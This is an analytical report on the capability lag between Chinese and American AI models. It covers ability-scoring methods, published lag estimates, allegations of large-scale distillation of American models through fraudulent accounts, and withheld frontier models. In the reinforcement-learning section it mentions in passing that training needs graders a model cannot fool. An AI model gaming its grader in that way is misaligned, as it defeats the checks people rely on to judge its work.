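CAISI's method is based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

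$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}.$$

A model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, are $e^{\theta_i-\delta_j}$, so when two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds. On the scale CAISI publishes, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by 10:

$$\frac{\text{odds}_A}{\text{odds}_B} = 10^{(R_A-R_B)/400}.$$

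CAISI rated V4-Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means that V4-Pro's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times lower. V4-Pro should solve 7% of tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, and 88% of tasks that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time. The same gap in ability can therefore produce a much larger difference in scores on a hard test than on an easy one.

A 14-fold difference in the odds of solving each task can produce a smaller difference in the overall scores, because averaging over easy and hard tasks shrinks the ratio. GPT-5.5 got 78% on PortBench and V4-Pro got 44%, a 4.5-fold difference in odds. Suppose a test has two tasks, which GPT-5.5 solves with probabilities of 97% and 50%. With odds 14 times lower, V4-Pro would solve them with probabilities of 70% and 7%. The average scores would be 73.5% and 38%, which also differ 4.5-fold in odds.

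The method doesn't require every model to take every test. CAISI's chart for V4-Pro combined 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and weighted five domains equally. The drawback is that the method gives each model a single ability score, although models are better at some things than others. V4-Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of nine tests, yet CAISI rated it 199 points lower.

Saturated tests are part of the reason. In this statistical model, the information a task gives about an AI's ability is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the AI's chance of solving the task. This is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and 0.03 when $p$ is 97%. V4-Pro's small leads in maths, where both AIs scored above 90%, therefore counted for much less than its deficits in hacking, programming and abstract reasoning.

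The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a similar method but works with whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. As scaling01 explains, each benchmark has a difficulty (the ability needed to score 50%) and a slope (how sharply scores rise with ability). The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best American models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

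### From ability to months

One way to measure a lag is to find an earlier leading model with the same score as the follower and count the months between their releases. Exact matches are rare because developers release models at intervals. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Kimi K3 scores 157.3, between GPT-5.3 Codex, which set an American record of 156.2 on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which raised it to 158.6 on 5 March. K3 came out on 16 July, 5.3 months after the last record it beat and 4.4 months after the first it did not beat.

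The other way is to fit a line through the leaders' scores and find when it reached the follower's level. Epoch AI's line reached K3's score of 157.3 around 10 February, which puts the model 5.1 months behind.

Matching a model to the first American model that scored higher can exaggerate small differences. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro came out four days apart in April 2026 and scored 151.0 and 149.2, a difference within the margin of error. V4-Pro scored just below GPT-5, released in August 2025, so matching puts it 8.5 months behind. K2.6 scored above both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, and the next American record didn't come until November, so matching puts it only 5.0 months behind. On the trend line, V4-Pro is 9.2 months behind and K2.6 is 7.6.

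The lag also depends on the date of the estimate. On 15 July the best Chinese model on the index was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and matching put China 7.1 months behind. A day later, with K3 out, the lag was 4.4 months. The lag grows by a day every day between the follower's releases, so an estimate made at one of its launches measures the lag at its shortest.

A trend line avoids these jumps, but it assumes steady progress and can hide a real change of pace. It also leaves the uncertainty in the follower's own score. Even if the American line is exactly right, K3's 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7 corresponds to a lag of 3.1 to 7.3 months.

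### The published estimates

These estimates cover different groups of models, skills and dates. The Stanford AI Index estimate, which The Next Web (2026) reported in April, is a percentage rather than a lag.

| Source | Date | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open and closed models, general ability, since 2023 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
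| Stanford's AI Index | March 2026 | Best Chinese and American models, users' votes | 2.7% |
| CAISI | May 2026 | V4-Pro and American models, five domains | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, four domains | About 6 months |
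| CAISI | September 2026 | GLM-5.3 and American models, hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's estimates of a seven-month lag for Chinese models and a four-month lag for open-weight models seem to conflict, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. They differ partly because the seven-month average covers a period that includes the 14 months it took a Chinese model to pass GPT-4, which ended in May 2024. The groups also differ. Meta's Llama models are American but count as open-weight, while Alibaba offers some of its best models, such as Qwen3-Max, only through an interface.

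The estimated lag also depends on the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up with a closed one. For the four-month figure, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of them. Under this rule, noisier scores produce a shorter lag, because a weaker model wins more often by luck. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's central score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

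CAISI's estimate of eight months is less of an outlier than it looks in the table. V4-Pro was also eight to nine months behind on Epoch AI's index. CAISI called V4-Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, whereas Epoch AI's average uses whichever open model has the highest score each day, which in late April was K2.6.

### One model on six yardsticks

GLM-5.2 is a good test of how much the choice of tasks matters, because many people measured it soon after its release in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated its lag on the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI row below uses Epoch AI's September data and counts from the first American model with a higher score.

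| Yardstick | Closed model matched with GLM-5.2 | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI, simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| ECI | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 |

K3's lag was shortest on the Artificial Analysis index, at 1.2 to 1.6 months by matching. According to scaling01, agent work and short programming problems make up 58% of that index, and Chinese developers have concentrated on both. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute as saying that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". Results like this are behind his claim, which is defensible for those tasks. But on FrontierMath, a set of very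 hard maths problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

Uneven progress among the leading models may explain why CAISI's and Epoch AI's hacking lags for GLM-5.3 differ. AISI described the advances of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as among the largest it had seen. GLM-5.3 came out in August, four months after those two models and about six months after February's leading models. If its hacking ability falls between the two groups, a small difference in scores or in the matching rule could change the estimated lag by two months.

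### Percentages

The AI Index figure of 2.7% comes from a leaderboard of users' votes. Leading models have ratings of around 1,500 on it, so 2.7% is about 40 points, which means the higher-rated model would win about 56% of votes between the two. Users can prefer an answer for its style, and many of their questions are easy enough for both models to answer well. A model with a small lead in votes can therefore have a large lead on difficult tasks.

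Bloomberg Intelligence found a "record-low" gap of 6% in July, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% in October, "the lowest on record". The July figure can't be on the same scale as the 2.7% in March, because 6% would not then have been a record low.

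A percentage gap on a rating scale means little because the zero point is arbitrary. On the ECI, K3 is 3.2% below Claude Fable 5. If Epoch AI had subtracted 100 from every score, the gap would be 8.2%, but the models would be the same and the lag would still be four to five months.

### The dispute over the trend

CAISI's May 2026 chart showed the Chinese trend line falling further behind the American one. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported this as China losing ground. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, objected that three of the nine tests (PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking puzzles) accounted for V4-Pro's low rating. They pointed out that the gap on the ECI had stayed at roughly three to seven months since R1.

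They are right that the result depends on those three tests, since V4-Pro roughly matched the recent Opus 4.6 on the other six. But both models nearly saturated four of those six, and a good method should give more weight to tests that still separate strong models from weak ones. The result is weak mainly because so few such tests were left. CAISI's published interval for V4-Pro is only 28 points either way. If GPT-5 was at V4-Pro's level, the American frontier had gained about 54 points a month since August 2025, so 28 points is about two weeks of progress. That interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of tests, which is much larger.

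Brand and Lambert also criticised CAISI and Epoch AI for testing models in simple, standardised scaffolds instead of the software their developers trained them to use. Better scaffolds would shorten the lag only if Chinese models gained more from them than the models they trail. Brand thinks open models are closer to the closed ones than the tests suggest, while Lambert thinks they are further behind.

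Epoch AI's later data allow a check on the trend that doesn't depend on CAISI's tests. The table gives the release-day lag of some of the Chinese models that set a national record on the ECI. The range reflects only the 90% interval for the Chinese model's score.

| Model | Release | Lag by matching | Lag by trend line | Range by trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 1.1 months | 2.2 months | 1.3 to 4.3 |
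| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 1.7 to 5.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 5.2 to 8.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 6.3 to 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 5.0 | 7.6 | 6.3 to 9.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 4.7 to 7.8 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 3.1 to 7.3 |

By either method, the lag was several months longer in early 2026 than when R1 came out. The ranges for R1 and K2.6 don't overlap, so CAISI's widening trend was probably real at the time. It also fits Brand and Lambert's point, since a gap can widen a good deal while staying between three and seven months. The later fall is less certain, because the ranges for K2.6 and K3 overlap.

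The choice of starting date affects the apparent trend as much as the error bars do. Almost any later Chinese model looks slow compared with R1, which followed OpenAI's first reasoning models by only a few months. But the gap has shrunk by roughly half or more since May 2024, when China was 14 months behind.

If the leader's score rises by $b_L$ points a year and the follower's by $b_F$, the lag grows each year by

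$$1 - \frac{b_F}{b_L} \text{ years}.$$

A straight line through all twelve Chinese records from R1 to K3 rises by 10.7 points a year, compared with 14.2 for the American line, so the lag would grow by about three months a year. Without K3, it would grow by about four months a year, and a forecast that changes this much with one model is a weak basis for policy.

Other measures show conflicting trends. In AISI's hacking tests, the gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. The Next Web reported that the best closed model's lead over the best open one on the leaderboard of users' votes grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3%. scaling01 found that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 if trends on the Artificial Analysis index continued, but would never do so if trends on the ECI continued. Epoch AI's average lag for open models rose from three months to four, but the corresponding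 score gap only rose from about 7 points to 8, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, so there may have been no change. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

Epoch AI thinks its figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and because the index leaves out models that closed developers haven't released.

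### How long the next step takes

A five-month lag means the leader was at the follower's present level five months ago. The follower may need more or less than five months to reach the leader's present level. scaling01 calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps, and found them very different for K3. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend on the ECI and estimated that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. This estimate depends on an ECI score for Mythos Preview that scaling01 estimated by converting its score on Anthropic's version of the index.

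The next step could take longer than the last because it may need more computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But a follower can skip some of the leader's experiments. AISI warned that its estimate of four to seven months did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

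GLM-5.3 came out four months after Mythos Preview and scored slightly higher on ExploitBench than the 57% CAISI had measured for that model, though with three attempts. In May, Dario Amodei had put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). GLM-5.3's result shows that a follower can match a large jump quickly when the skill is narrow, but it doesn't refute Amodei's estimate, because GLM-5.3 did much worse on long attacks than on short ones.

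Nearly all these estimates measure the lag from release dates, so they also don't show how advanced either side's unreleased models are. If an American developer holds a model back for three months and a Chinese developer releases its model at once, the true gap between their best systems is three months longer than the measured gap.

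## Distillation from Western models and what it does to the inference

A follower can keep within a few months of a leader partly by learning from the leader's models. *Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. The more distillation contributed to a Chinese model, the less evidence the model provides of what its developer could have built alone.

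### What a student can learn through an interface

In the technical sense of distillation, which researchers introduced in 2015, a student model learns to match the probability a teacher model gives to every possible next token. Nathan Lambert explained in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that closed models don't give customers enough information to do this. Customers get mainly text, which they can use in at least three ways.

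- *Training on answers* means collecting the teacher's responses to many prompts and fine-tuning the student to predict them. In agent work, the responses include which tools the teacher used and when.
- *Training on reasoning traces* adds the steps the teacher worked through before it answered. A trace can teach a method, while an answer alone gives only the result. Developers of closed models usually hide the traces, probably in part to prevent distillation.
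- *Using the teacher as a grader* means that the student writes its own answers, the teacher scores them, and reinforcement learning rewards high scores. The student gets the teacher's judgment without copying its wording.

DeepSeek's published settings imply that R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training. Using another company's model to grade each one would have taken as many requests. DeepSeek instead scored them with automatic correctness checks, which cost little.

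DeepSeek also distils between its own models, which has caused some confusion. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company prepared R1 for reinforcement learning with a few thousand examples of reasoning written by R1-Zero. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more conversational style, and V3 tidied the text. DeepSeek then trained six smaller models on R1's outputs and called them distilled. DeepSeek had built the teacher in these cases, so it isn't admitting that it copied anyone when its papers use the word "distilled".

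### The allegations

In January 2025, soon after R1's release, press reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI began to raise the matter privately, according to the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quoted OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation. The claim, if true, shows that DeepSeek collected outputs, but not which model it trained on them or how much that model gained.

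Eleven days later, Anthropic published the first detailed counts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic accused a fourth developer, Alibaba, of using almost 25,000 more between 22 April and 5 June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

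| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic thinks the developer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent work, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

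Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and that details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It attributed traffic to MiniMax partly by comparing the timing with MiniMax's product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch quickly to better models, so this is weaker evidence of distillation than the links to named staff. Only Anthropic has the full records. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 think tank report, cautions that nobody has independently verified the counts.

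The US government adopted the accusation in April 2026. Kratsios of the White House wrote that distillation let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) went further, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests". The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is a weak argument because a company can collect a great deal of data and gain little from it.

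The agencies' account of DeepSeek also conflicts with the models' release dates. They list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out more than six months after both. They may have meant later updates to R1 and V3. In that case, much of their list is irrelevant to the releases that moved markets in January 2025 and to the $5.6 million cost figure they call misleading. Older models on the list, such as GPT-4o, could still have contributed to the original V3 and R1.

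In November 2026, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The committees had consulted American AI developers, received classified briefings and drawn on the September advisory. Their agreement with the agencies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from a separate investigation would be, at least for readers who can't see the classified material.

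### The replies

In its fullest reply, DeepSeek told the referees who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. But it acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from web pages, which include text written by AI. DeepSeek is more specific in a statement in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, where it says that it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, and that it didn't add such material on purpose.

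Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the rebuttal as convincing as one could expect in any publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, couldn't be completely sure that R1 had not trained on OpenAI examples, but based on other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method, he thought DeepSeek probably hadn't needed them. As reported, the denial covers only R1's use of reasoning examples from OpenAI, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's later claims about Claude.

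The Chinese developers have otherwise said little. DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's memo, nor did Alibaba to questions about Anthropic's letter. None of the six companies named in the September advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesperson, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development. The companies' silence is weak evidence either way, since a lawyer would probably recommend it whether or not a company was guilty.

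### Traces in the model itself

Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert (posting as natolambert) explained that a student model trained to predict a teacher's text picks up phrases that recur in it, including statements of the teacher's identity. Lambert thought this happened mainly when the training data included the teacher's reasoning.

A model could also learn to call itself Claude or ChatGPT from chatbot conversations that people post online, even if its developer never sent either model a request. DeepSeek's admission that OpenAI's answers were common in V3-Base's training data makes this explanation more plausible for ChatGPT. A model that gives its own name may still have been distilled, since a developer can delete the teacher's name from the training data with a simple search.

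Stylistic similarity has the same weakness. A classifier, a program trained to sort texts by their source, can measure how often a student's answers resemble those of a particular teacher. For this to be evidence of distillation, models that never trained on the teacher must resemble it less. Suppose a test flags 90% of real students and 5% of other models. If distillation and its absence seemed equally likely beforehand, a positive result raises the probability of distillation to

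$$\frac{0.90}{0.90+0.05} \approx 95\%.$$

If AI text on the web makes the test flag 60% of models that were never deliberately distilled, the same result raises the probability of deliberate distillation only to 60%. Testing more answers doesn't help, because it reduces random error but not the resemblance caused by web text.

The real error rate is also hard to measure. The six small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs could serve as known students, but few models are certain to have learned nothing from a teacher. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, doubted that even Microsoft, which had tried, could keep all AI reasoning traces out of a model's training data. The test for traces of training chips was easier to validate, because Unemployment Labs had 24 models whose hardware was known.

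A positive result can also point to the wrong teacher. If Moonshot trained a model on DeepSeek's outputs and DeepSeek had trained on Claude's, Moonshot's model might resemble Claude without Moonshot having used Claude. Beren says Chinese developers do distil from one another.

Even a test that withstood all these problems would show only that a student had learned from a teacher, not how much the student improved.

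### How much the alleged exchanges could contribute

Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens through the exchanges Anthropic alleged in February, with MiniMax collecting most of them, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is 1% to 3% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pre-train V3, but 8 to 20 times the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model Lambert worked on, so it could make a real difference to post-training.

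The estimate depends on the length of an exchange, which Anthropic didn't disclose. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be about 16 billion tokens. An exchange may also be only one step of a task. If a coding task takes 50 requests, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges cover 260,000 tasks. The actual amount of distillation could also be larger than the estimate, because Anthropic may have missed some of the traffic and its figures exclude distillation from other American models.

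Lambert called the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude negligible. That is reasonable if DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, because 150,000 exchanges would have covered less than 3% of the answers in R1-Zero's training. It is less certain if DeepSeek used the exchanges as training examples, because a small, carefully chosen set can matter more than its share of the tokens suggests. R1's fine-tuning data had about 800,000 example answers, and the set that prepared it for reinforcement learning had only thousands.

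The reported volumes don't match the strength of the resulting models. Moonshot's count is about an eighth of Alibaba's, yet in July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook Alibaba's best model on the ECI. This comparison isn't a fair test of distillation's value, because Anthropic's Moonshot figure dates from February, and Moonshot may have collected much more for K3 afterwards. The security agencies wrote that Moonshot trained K3 on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thought the timing made Fable unlikely to have had any effect. The agencies may know things about Moonshot's data that Lambert doesn't, but they didn't publish an estimate of the effect.

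### Why reinforcement learning weakens the case

Lambert and Beren both argue that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning contributes more to a model's ability. In reinforcement learning, a model learns mainly from its own attempts, and another model's answers are a poor substitute, so the developer has to pay for most of the computing itself. The developer also needs good practice tasks and graders the model can't fool, which Beren considers bigger obstacles than a shortage of starting examples.

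R1-Zero is the best evidence for those who argue that DeepSeek could develop R1's reasoning without distilling American models. Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME exam from 15.6% to 77.9% without any example answers to imitate. R1's starting examples came from R1-Zero, so DeepSeek did not need an American model to produce them at that stage.

But the base model's starting ability matters, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. For each question R1-Zero wrote 16 answers, and DeepSeek's method compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

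$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same reward for correctness, and the model learns nothing from that question about how to solve it. When the chance of a correct answer is $p$, the chance that the group contains both right and wrong answers is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}-p^{16}.$$

When $p$ is 15.6%, 93% of questions are useful for reinforcement learning. That share falls to 15% when $p$ is 1%, and to under 2% when $p$ is 0.1%. Copied examples that raise $p$ from 0.1% to 1% would barely improve a model's benchmark score, but they would give reinforcement learning about nine times as many useful questions.

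Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* noted that V3-Base may have been a good starting point partly because its web data included AI-written text. So R1-Zero shows that DeepSeek could teach a model to reason without a set of copied reasoning traces, but not that it could have done so from a base model trained on no AI-written text. American developers also train on web data, so benefiting from this text isn't unique to DeepSeek.

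Distillation probably helps most when a developer enters a field where it has little data and its model almost always fails. Lambert gave the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American developers are far ahead. A few good answers from their models could get training started. Beren points out that even then, a developer could train without distillation by generating many answers with its own model and training on the correct ones, though this would take more computing.

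Both writers have experience building models, but neither is neutral. Lambert has worked on open models trained partly on synthetic data, and Beren's company, Zyphra, distils from other models. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. Kyle Chan's testimony to a House committee in April 2026 is therefore useful. He called the campaigns serious and wanted them stopped, but he told the committee that they don't fully explain Chinese progress.

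### What the two readings imply

Suppose distillation from American models contributed a lot to K3, and it would have scored three points lower on the ECI without it. At the American pace of 14 points a year, three points are worth about 2.6 months, so a model 5.1 months behind would have been 7.7 months behind. The three-point figure is illustrative, because nobody has published a measurement of the actual effect.

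The maker's cost figure would also leave out the price of the outputs and the cost of developing the model that produced them. If all 800,000 of R1's fine-tuning examples had come from OpenAI's o1, at 4,000 tokens each and the list price of $60 per million tokens, they would have cost $192,000, or about 3% of the published cost of V3 and R1 together. Developing o1 cost far more, but a developer that trains on its outputs doesn't have to repeat that work. The agencies are right that DeepSeek's $5.6 million excludes any benefit from distillation, but adding a fair price for the data wouldn't change the figure much.

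Lambert describes distillation as a way of obtaining more computing, since the teacher runs on someone else's chips, but the amount seems modest. At the speed LMSYS measured for V3 on rented H100s, generating 400 billion tokens would take about 40,000 GPU-hours, or 1.4% of V3's final training run. Claude may need ten times as much computing per token, which would still be only a seventh of that run. The student's developer mostly gains access to a stronger model's ability, so a large contribution from distillation would not imply that the developer secretly had many more chips.

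If little of the capability was copied, the release is better evidence that its maker has strong methods and enough computing power of its own. The maker would then probably keep improving even if American companies cut off access. It could also overtake them more easily, although a developer that relies on distillation could still do so. Lambert recalled that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was once ahead of the larger Opus line, and thought that good distillation from Opus within the company was a large part of the reason.

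Chinese developers could replace the data they get from American models. Beren notes that American developers pay experts in subjects such as maths and medicine to write out solutions, and that China has plenty of experts who could do the same. Using models is cheaper and easier. On this view, distillation saves time and money, and losing it would slow Chinese developers but wouldn't limit what they can eventually do.

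### What would settle it

An American company could test, without relying on style, whether an open-weight model was trained on its outputs. For each response it sent to suspected accounts, it would generate a second response to the same prompt, using the same version of its model and the same settings. Then it would check which of the two responses has the higher probability under the open-weight model. If that model never trained on the original responses, and nobody had published them, the original should have the higher probability half the time. In 10,000 pairs, a rate of 52% would be four standard deviations above that. General AI text on the web can't explain such a result, because both responses come from the same company model. A negative result would be weaker evidence, since the developer might have rewritten the responses or used the company's model only as a grader.

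To measure how much distillation contributed, a developer would need to train two copies of the same base model with the same reinforcement learning, give only one of them the teacher's data, and compare them on held-out tests. Chinese developers may already have run such comparisons privately. Outsiders could run them on a smaller open-weight model, though the result might not carry over to a system the size of K3. Lambert noted that the strongest teacher is often not the best one for a given student, so a single pair of models wouldn't be enough.

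Results on tasks that the teacher refuses to do offer a partial check for distillation. GLM-5.3 scored well above Claude Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench, and closed models' safeguards make it hard to collect working attacks from them, so Z.ai is unlikely to have gained this ability mainly by copying attacks. The Next Web reports the agencies' claim that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. Those tokens could still have improved the general programming skill on which the attacks depend. Z.ai's statement that all of GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training doesn't rule this out, because distilled data would usually enter at that stage.

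An effective cut-off of access to American models would be the most informative event. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies, which have more data of their own. If the agencies are right that distillation is the core of Chinese development, the slowdown should be large and lasting across all six companies. A longer lag alone wouldn't show which view is right, because tighter chip controls could also cause it. It would be more useful to compare developers that have similar access to chips but relied on American models to different degrees before the cut-off.

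## Unreleased models and selective disclosure

The surest way to stop rivals from distilling a model is not to release it. Developers also hold models back because they need time to test them, may lack the chips to serve them, or built them only as experiments. A developer's best model is therefore often better than its best public one, and a lag measured from release dates can overstate or understate the real gap between rivals.

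### What Anthropic and OpenAI have held back

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version on 24 February 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). A month later, outsiders learned of the model through an accidental data leak (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). Anthropic announced it on 7 April but offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. The company had found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Anthropic's formal safety policy had not required it to withhold the model.

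Governments can hold models back too. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government later lifted the restriction on Fable. In the meantime, Anthropic's best public model was weaker than before, although the company was no less capable.

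OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In early September, it announced that it would soon release Astra broadly but limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

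Some models are never released. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described an internal "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

Model 2's lead over Mythos 5, Anthropic's best released model at the time, depends on the test. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi noted a lead of only 1.5 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or a little over a month of progress at the American pace of 14 points a year. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. The older Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%, higher than Mythos 5, so this test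 doesn't measure the same thing as the index. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, so outsiders have little chance of measuring the lead well.

By November, unreleased models seem to have been even further ahead of public ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees doubted that the companies could release them safely. The sources are anonymous and "far more powerful" is not a measurement, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

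A proof produced by an unreleased model is unusually good evidence of the model's ability, because mathematicians can check it without using the model or trusting its owner. It sets a lower bound on the model's mathematical ability, but doesn't show how many attempts failed or how much a person helped. A big lead in mathematics also need not mean an equal lead in other areas, such as office work.

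### What Chinese developers are known to have held back

The best-documented Chinese delay is much shorter. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 through its subscription and paid interface, but planned to withhold the weights for about two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Anyone could use the model during that time, so the delay doesn't affect a lag measured from launch. The delay mattered for safety because a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them.

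Z.ai had also let the public use a model without saying whose it was. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a model called Ox Alpha became popular on OpenRouter before Z.ai confirmed that it was GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3. An analyst who went by the date of Z.ai's announcement would have placed the company's progress slightly too late.

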